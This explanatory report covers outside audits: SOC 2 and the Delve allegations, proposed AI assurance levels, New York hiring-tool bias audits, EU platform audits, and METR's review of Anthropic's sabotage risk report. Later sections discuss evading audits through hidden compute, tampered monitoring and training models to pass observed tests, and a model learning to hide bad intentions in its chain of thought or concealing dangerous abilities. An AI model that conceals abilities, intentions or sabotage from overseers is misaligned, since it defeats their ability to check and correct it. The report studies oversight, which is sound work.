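SOC 2 concerns the controls at a service company, such as a cloud provider or the vendor of the hiring tool. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The result is a report containing an accountant's opinion, though people often call it certification. US states license the accounting firms that sign these reports, and other accountants periodically review their work. No separate body accredits firms for SOC 2 the way UKAS accredits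 certification bodies.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, accountants test whether the controls worked over six to twelve months, as 7ASecurity's *SOC 2 Compliance* (2026) explains. They might pick 20 of the year's software changes and check that someone approved each one. The report lists the tests and any failures, so it is more informative than a certificate, but companies usually show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

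A vendor could pass all of these tests with a tool that discriminates. Its controls might protect applicants' data and stop unauthorised changes to a scoring formula that was unfair from the start. Processing integrity comes closest to addressing this, but it concerns whether the system processes data completely and accurately as intended, which a discriminatory system can do. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that some frontier companies hire conventional security auditors, but that methods for assessing AI-specific risks, such as the theft of model weights, are far less developed.

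### The allegations against Delve

A report is worth even less if nobody did the work behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a US start-up that automates preparation for SOC 2 and similar audits, of selling such reports. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company faked evidence, wrote conclusions for audit firms that approved them without real checks, and told clients they complied fully when it had skipped major requirements. The writer also described Delve's "US-based auditors" as Indian certification mills operating through American shell companies.

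Delve denies this. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Delve's founders said on 3 April that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. They called the source a malicious attacker, not a whistleblower, but The Tech describes DeepDelver as a former client. Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, and one founder described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* adds that the company said it was removing some audit firms from its network.

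The template explanation could account for some of the evidence. Honest auditors also reuse wording, so two reports that describe a control in the same sentence are weak evidence of wrongdoing. Identical test results would be much harder to explain, because two companies rarely have the same records and lapses. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and says that the conclusions were written in advance. But the leaked documents were drafts, which an auditor can still change. Checking signed reports with the same conclusions against the clients' records would provide stronger evidence.

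Captain Compliance also says that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of several certifications, far less than established auditors charge. Software can save auditors a lot of work, so a low price does not prove fraud, but the audit fees in Gujarat were also too low to pay for proper measurements. The companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the liability, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), so a buyer could reasonably ask an unusually cheap auditor how many records it examined.

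A client may also deceive an honest auditor. WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor* (2026) describes US charges against a manager at a cloud computing contractor, who allegedly claimed that security controls were in place and hid deficiencies from an audit. The case does not involve AI, but the alleged method would work just as well against an auditor who relied on an AI company's own account of its safeguards.

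### Four levels of assurance for frontier companies

Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels so that readers can see how much an auditor took on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
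| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
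| 4, very high | Continuous | As in level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is a negative conclusion, like the accountants' limited assurance. Such an audit should find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. It could easily miss cases where staff don't do what the documents say. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call this an audit.

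Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, and they should notice if it published only its best results. The company could still conceal a problem in an area the auditors did not sample.

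At level 3, the auditor can examine anything and observes training runs and major decisions as they happen. The certificate lapses automatically after a material change. Most attempts at concealment should fail, but a company might still hide something by tampering with the monitoring equipment. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit.

Level 4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the United States and China each checking that the other's developers respect an agreement. Several independent teams would inspect the company without sharing equipment or staff, and would try to defeat their own checks. Governments would probably have to take part.

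Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought auditors might reach level 3 by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but described both dates as uncertain.

One obstacle to outside assurance is establishing that nothing has been missed. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry model weights out of a building on a USB stick, and an auditor has to be confident that neither has happened. Auditors could look for hidden models by comparing a company's computing power with the work it reports, a method known as compute accounting. If a developer can do 100 units of computing a month and accounts for 97, it cannot have secretly trained a dangerous model that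 takes ten units in that month. But after four months the unexplained computing adds up to 12 units, which would be enough. The method also depends on the records of the 97 units being genuine.

Auditors also lack tools to follow systems that change from day to day. The simplest remedy is to place auditors inside the company permanently, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants, but this makes it harder to overcome the remaining obstacle, secrecy. Cryptographic methods might let a company prove a fact without revealing the underlying data, but they are still too slow for frontier models.

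### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the work

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and would restrict moves between auditors and developers for a period. They also want audit firms to keep consulting separate from auditing and to disclose financial ties. Their standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for an easy audit. These rules may be hard to apply strictly, because many AI experts have worked for a frontier company or hold its shares. As a compromise, a recent employee could do specific technical work for an audit without leading it.

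In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that earned the same amount from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and more than ten to stay below 10%. The Future of Life Institute graded only nine companies in its latest index, so an auditor that specialised in AI could audit all nine and still exceed the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other business.

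A fee that does not depend on the result still leaves the auditor hoping for another contract. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment, each with drawbacks:

- Insurers need accurate estimates of risk, which gives them a reason to hire strict auditors. They have less reason to care about harms that their policies exclude or that exceed the limit of cover.
- Regulators could pay auditors from a central pool. The Gujarat trial used one, but only together with random assignment and re-checks.
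- Businesses that use the models in regulated or high-stakes sectors could pay. Each of them would prefer to let another customer bear the cost.
- The industry could fund audits through a levy. If an industry body controlled the money, developers might still influence the choice of auditor.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these, because there is little evidence about how they work, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger audit market. Their proposal to take the choice of auditor away from developers would also limit such organisations' freedom to win clients, so it is not simply self-serving.

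Someone also has to check the auditors. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for firms that audit listed companies and to inspect their work. In one inspection, the PCAOB reviewed two audits by a firm with only one partner doing such audits, and reported serious deficiencies in both. Investors who had relied on that partner's opinions could learn about the deficiencies without seeing the working papers.

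Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine those that failed or revoke their accreditation. It could also give a second audit team the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. Governments would approve its standards, and several could appoint board members so that no single government controlled it. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

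Accreditation would start with basic competence in AI, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. Specialists without accreditation could still carry out technical tests under an accredited lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers as a large source of new auditors. These measures would not remove the need to change who pays auditors, since Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest despite its oversight board.

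### Narrower reviews

An audit can be limited to part of a company. A compliance review, for example, covers only a developer's safety framework. Homewood and colleagues pose six practical questions about such reviews: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each question, they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

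A company can be more ambitious about some aspects of a review than others. For example, it might give the reviewer full access but publish almost nothing, so its board would learn a lot and the public very little. Compliance reviews could encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because vague commitments are hard to break. Reviewers could counter this by listing the commitments that were too vague to assess instead of counting them as passes.

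Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a process for ordinary users of AI as well as developers. Their prototype has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life;
- interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people whom the system affects;
- a rubric for grading both the way people built the system and its results;
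- a template for the final report.

The rubric would be useful for the retailer because it assesses both the company's procedures and the tool's effect on applicants. Kim and colleagues applied the process to a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a tool that a public agency used to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early signs that the process is usable and finds problems specific to each system, and that assessors need to adapt it and time it carefully.

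Those tests show that the process can work when its inventors run it, but not whether two separate teams would give the same system the same grade, or whether systems with better grades do less harm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established that good procedures cause good results. They define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Staff from another department of the same company could meet that definition, but they would fall well short of NIST's.

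Frontier developers favour a more flexible arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outsiders: confirming a company's own assessment, testing its safety claims with their own methods, and supplying expertise and staff that it lacks. Outsiders who only supply staff do not provide assurance, because they are helping with the company's own tests.

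In the Forum's account of confirmation, an assessor with limited time might repeat only tests with surprising results, or those where a model fell just short of a dangerous threshold. Repetition can reveal coding errors and results that depend on small changes in wording, but not whether the test measured the right thing, so the Forum also describes reviews of test design. For example, a reviewer might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of biology.

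The Forum disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about who should control outside assessments. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look, and these assessments complement internal work without replacing it. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to keep their internal safety work, but they want auditors to choose the methods and follow problems outside the original scope. A company that controls the scope can gain a lot without lying, as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model illustrates. The Forum's arrangement may help developers find faults, but it leaves the scope to them and so gives sceptical outsiders less reason to believe a favourable result.

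### Standards, staff, cost and secrets

The lack of agreed standards weakens some audits more than others. The Frontier Model Forum says that, without technical standards, assessors design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare. This matters little when an audit checks whether a developer ran a test it had promised to run, but a great deal when it checks whether the test was good enough, because the developer could then look for an auditor with easier criteria. Standards can also cause problems if they take years to update while AI systems change within months.

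The shortage of auditors is a serious problem for outside assurance. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK government's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Accounting and security firms could supply people who can examine records, but few of them can judge whether a test of a model's ability to help make biological weapons is sound.

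Liability could further reduce the supply of auditors. A small auditor might refuse to assess the most dangerous models because a lawsuit could far exceed its fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn that overly broad protection could leave neither the auditor nor the developer responsible for harm.

A leading developer can afford a million-dollar audit, but the expense could stop a start-up from launching a product. Voluntary audits also put careful companies at a disadvantage if their rivals save the money and make the same claims. These are reasons to match the level of assurance to the risk and apply it to every company that poses that risk. A retailer with one hiring tool, for example, does not need several years of continuous monitoring.

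Audits do create security risks, as developers say, because each person with access to model weights is another target for thieves. Companies already manage similar risks in mergers, where a small vetted team examines confidential files in a controlled setting. AI auditors could work on company premises, with sensitive material divided among them. But an auditor who sees only one part of a company is more likely to commit an abstraction error, so a lead auditor needs to see enough to connect the findings. The setting must also prevent the company from watching the tests, or the company could train its next model to pass them.

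The greatest danger may be that audits become a formality. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* complains that SOC 2 had already become a checkbox exercise before the allegations against Delve. Brundage and colleagues fear the same for AI, because companies will work towards whatever auditors measure. Auditors can make this harder by varying their tests and trying to break systems in ways that no checklist covers, but this takes more time and requires experts, who are scarce. If a government requires audits faster than it can find people to do them properly, companies will still need signed reports by the deadline, and the auditors who can supply them will be those who look least closely.

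## What happened where the law required algorithm audits

New York City requires yearly audits of hiring algorithms, and the European Union requires them for the largest online platforms. In both places the company chooses and pays its own auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the trial. Before these laws, audits were voluntary, and two audits of hiring software from that period show how a company can use a favourable report.

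### Voluntary audits of hiring software

In 2020 HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its hiring software. ORCAA examined only one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. It did not examine the analysis of applicants' faces, which critics had attacked and HireVue was abandoning. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Anyone who wanted to check this against the report had to accept restrictive terms before downloading it. An employer that read only the announcement could easily have thought ORCAA had cleared the whole product.

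Another vendor, pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played computer games. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to check whether its software carried out the bias tests that the company described. They found that it did, and published their methods in 2021 in a paper written jointly with pymetrics staff. This was good evidence that the software ran the tests. The researchers did not establish whether people who did well at the games also did well in the job, and an employer told only that the software was "independently audited" would not know about this limit.

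### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The employer must make sure that the tool has been audited, even if it rents the tool from a vendor, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The vendor may arrange the audit. The department, which enforces the law, does not approve auditors. An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool and has no job with, or financial stake in, the employer or vendor.

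The employer must post a summary on its website. This has to give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and the number of applicants in each group of sex, race and ethnicity. It must also give an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination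 laws.

An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's example also breaks applicants down by sex and race together. Only one ratio in that breakdown is below 0.8, the one for Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven out of 17. They make up 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could omit them. The exemption has a statistical justification, since selecting one more of these women would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But it often leaves the smallest groups without any figures. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

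### How a posted ratio can mislead

Some tools score each applicant and let the employer decide how high a score is enough. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a retailer, and 50 of each score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1 because the two shares are equal, even if the retailer interviewed only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them were men. Women would then get interviews at a third of the rate for men.

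The rules also allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance appears to merge all the data, which blurs the differences between jobs and between employers. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one employer, and 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5 for the disadvantaged sex, but the pooled ratio is 1 because the tool selects 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women overall.

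Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Four employers posted reports on HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one of these, the auditor used a random number generator to score invented applicants, which cannot show how the tool treats real applicants.

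Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors are not allowed to use software to guess it. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the true ratio would be 0.67 if the tool rejected them all and 1 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit with enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, since the applicants with missing information would all have to belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

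Even so, the posted audits include unfavourable results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. *Null Compliance*, which covers an earlier and smaller set, found only nine such ratios out of 386. The two results are closer than they look, because the 386 ratios came from just 13 separate reports. With about 30 ratios per report, low ones can be rare overall and still appear in many reports.

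### Why a missing audit proved nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. After checking the results and asking employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

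The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A retailer's scoring tool is covered if only the highest scorers reach a recruiter, because the score alone decides who gets through. If the retailer sent every application to the recruiter and counted the score equally with work experience, it could use the same tool without an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight the retailer gives the score, and the retailer does not have to report that it has decided the law does not apply.

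*Null Compliance* takes its title from cases where an employer has posted no audit and outsiders cannot tell why. The employer might not use the kind of tool the law covers, might not have heard of the law, or might have concluded that its tool was outside the rules. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or have received bad results and kept them private. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York in order to comply, a change that a count of posted audits would miss.

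Employers can hide a bad result by not publishing it, as in Dye's model, and some evidence suggests that they did. Several auditors in a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

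An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to post a bad audit result, even though Local Law 144 requires it to. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for repeated violations, or $547,500 a year. An employer with a 10% chance of paying all of that faces an expected cost of about $55,000, but a posted ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

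### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. City officials had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public.

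The comparison shows how much the result depends on who does the review and how thoroughly. When the department judged these cases, it did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The 17 are still only potential violations, and the department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it was poorly placed to find such evidence, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already posted audits. The exercise could not detect an employer that should have posted one and had not.

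The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and few people complained. When state auditors called the city's information line to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator advised one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working line would help only applicants who knew that an algorithm had screened them, and employers that ignore the law do not tell applicants this.

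The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it agreed to improve how it handles complaints and to check whether employers renew their audits each year. Citing limited resources, it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the refusals they report leave the largest weakness in place. The City of New York has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

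### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for online platforms and search engines that reach about 45 million people in the EU each month, a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and publishes a list. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026.

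Article 37 of the Act requires each of these services to have an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company has met its duties under the Act (quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). Some of these duties are specific, such as promptly telling users what the platform has decided about content they reported. Articles 34 and 35 are broader, requiring platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and public health. These duties cover the recommender systems that choose what each user sees.

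The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable for making them. The platform publishes the audit and its own account of what it has done in response.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of reports, which platforms published in late 2024 and late 2025. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

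| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

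These auditors were clearly willing to fail the clients that paid them. They gave most services a negative overall opinion in both rounds, although they found them compliant with most of their duties. The failures were concentrated in duties that are easy to check. In 2025, auditors gave negative opinions most often on the duty to notify users of decisions and tell them how to appeal, in 43% of reports.

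Auditors were much more lenient on systemic risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks. Platforms must carry out a new assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Three auditors, for example, advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do this, but did not identify a particular feature that should have been assessed, because that would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

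The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes one of the reports already out, in which FTI Consulting gave Pornhub a negative opinion on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would harm adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument. The auditor was firm, but its first negative opinion had not changed the company's policy.

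### Declining to conclude

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on the main systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was already investigating. EY, which audited Facebook, reached no conclusion on 14 provisions, explaining that the Commission might have significant evidence that EY had not seen. In the second round, Facebook, Instagram and the retailer Zalando had the highest shares of duties without a conclusion, between 17% and 20%. Zalando's auditors cited insufficient evidence, but for Facebook and Instagram the main reason was again the Commission's investigations.

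The European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission was investigating. Albert suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) argues that nothing in Article 37 explicitly allows an auditor to skip a duty because it is under investigation. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the obstacle. The investigations were public, so outsiders learned almost nothing new when an auditor cited one as the reason for not giving a conclusion.

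FTI Consulting audited X in 2024, while the Commission was investigating the company, and gave negative opinions on parts of its risk assessment and mitigation. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed but did not provide it. X then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating.

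Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second, and X had received the most critical report. X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But the change removed FTI's negative opinions from the current record without showing that X had fixed the problems.

The table's percentages for single duties include only those on which an auditor reached a conclusion. When an auditor replaces a negative opinion with no opinion, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform has not improved. KPMG notes that X's second report contained no negative opinion on any single duty, although BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. Some of the fall from 11% to 6% therefore reflects what auditors chose to judge, but KPMG does not say how much.

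### What auditors examined in recommender systems

The Act requires platforms to explain the main factors their recommender systems use, and to offer at least one version that does not rely on a profile of the user. KPMG found no negative opinions on these duties in 2025. The value of that result depends on how auditors reached their opinions.

For YouTube's first audit, EY inspected code and documents and confirmed that the system's main factors matched those on YouTube's public website. This is useful evidence that YouTube described its system accurately, but it does not show how the system affects users. EY stated in its report that it gives no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" because algorithms may contain biases and may not work as intended. Holznagel objects that these risks are a reason to test the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and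 Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar disclaimers.

Auditors also let companies define what the law required of them. Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY would not interpret the law, so where Meta had defined a vague term, EY used that definition. For instance, Meta defined a "timely" response to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours, which may be reasonable.

Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep a user's choice of the version without profiling. Anyone with a phone and an account could have tested this by selecting that version, closing the app and reopening it. Holznagel notes that EY's report did not mention the problem, and suggests that EY missed it because the firm had never worked out what the duty required. Solarova and Pecher (2026) studied how audits handled recommender systems, the profiling of minors and advertising based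 on sensitive data, and observe that little is known about how well current audits verify compliance.

### Auditors and the Commission on the same platforms

The Commission makes its own findings, so it should be possible to check the auditors' conclusions against them. So far, the record allows only a rough comparison.

| Company or service | Auditors | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X | Negative on parts of its risk management in 2024; no conclusion in 2025 on duties under investigation | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties |
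| AliExpress | No conclusion on its main systemic-risk duties in 2024 | Fined it €550 million in 2026 over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| Temu | No published audit by December 2025 | Fined it about €200 million in 2026 |
| Meta | No overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram in 2025 | Reached a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Act |

The fines total €870 million, according to Scott (2026) in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, and AliExpress and Temu account for 86% of that. None of the auditors' reports in the table clearly warned customers about how either marketplace handled these risks. FTI's report on X came closest to an early warning, but it cannot yet count as a correct prediction on systemic risk, because the Commission's first fine against X concerned transparency and left the risk investigation open.

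The table doesn't prove that auditors were wrong either. Auditors so often withhold an opinion on the duties the Commission is investigating that nobody can calculate how often they pass a platform it later penalises. The Commission also works too slowly to provide many test cases. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information under the Act and opened 15 investigations, of which only three had ended, two with binding promises and one with a fine. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may decline to judge duties under investigation. A year later it opened a six-week consultation on how the whole Act has performed.

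### Definitions, scope, publication and enforcement

The two regimes differ most clearly in who decides whether the law applies. The Commission names the platforms that must be audited, so when Temu and the pornography site XNXX published no audit in 2025, KPMG could identify both as missing. New York has no such list, so when an employer posts no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it needed one. The city could change this by requiring every large employer to declare which hiring software it uses and why each tool does or does not need an audit. If a declaration were false, an investigator would have a specific claim to disprove.

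New York's law requires one precise calculation, which any auditor can repeat but which leaves out disability, age and whether the tool picks good employees. The EU's law covers nearly everything that matters, but in terms so broad that auditors fall back on checking paperwork. The auditors were strict about notifying users, which suggests that they will fail a paying client when the duty is specific. The Commission could therefore get more from audits by prescribing some tests of recommender systems, such as running dummy accounts and recording what the system shows them.

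Audits need to stay public even if an employer changes its mind about publishing them. Some New York employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared while Gerchick and colleagues were studying it. They recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would keep them in a single public archive. If auditors had to file the results themselves, an employer could not withhold an audit it disliked. In Europe the reports are public and run to hundreds of pages, but Albert says that researchers found it hard to work out what evidence the auditors had relied on. Such reports are of limited use to an insurer or regulator who cannot tell how many accounts, decisions or lines of code the auditor examined.

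The EU can impose penalties large enough to matter, but it has mostly done so after its own investigations, and X could ignore its first auditor's advice on systemic risk while an investigation was under way. New York's penalties are small, and its officials rarely look for violations. The Commission could give auditors a stronger reason to be accurate by requiring an opinion on every duty, including those under investigation, and publishing after each decision whether the auditor had reached the same conclusion. After a few years, outsiders could start to estimate each audit firm's error rate, which they can't do now because auditors withhold their opinions on duties under investigation.

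## Outside reviews inside frontier AI companies

Outside reviews of frontier AI companies' internal work have mostly been done by agreement, so the company helps decide what the reviewer sees, how long the review lasts and what the public may read afterwards. The non-profit METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports at least five times since October 2025, on terms that changed over time. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. AI companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they use to measure and charge for model use.

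### The first review

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as misaligned action that a model takes on its own and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the argument and how METR checked it.

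On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report, and METR published its review on 28 October. The team saw the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also allowed it to ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

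METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that it knew nothing else that researchers would consider essential. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer to be false could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers, so that it could compare their accounts with Anthropic's.

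By the time of publication, METR had managed only one such interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak test. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false and would say so, interviewing one of them at random would have a 20% chance of exposing it, and interviewing ten would have an 89% chance.

The checklist also helped Anthropic find a mistake in its account of its own training. Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The answer matters because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible,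 and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest.

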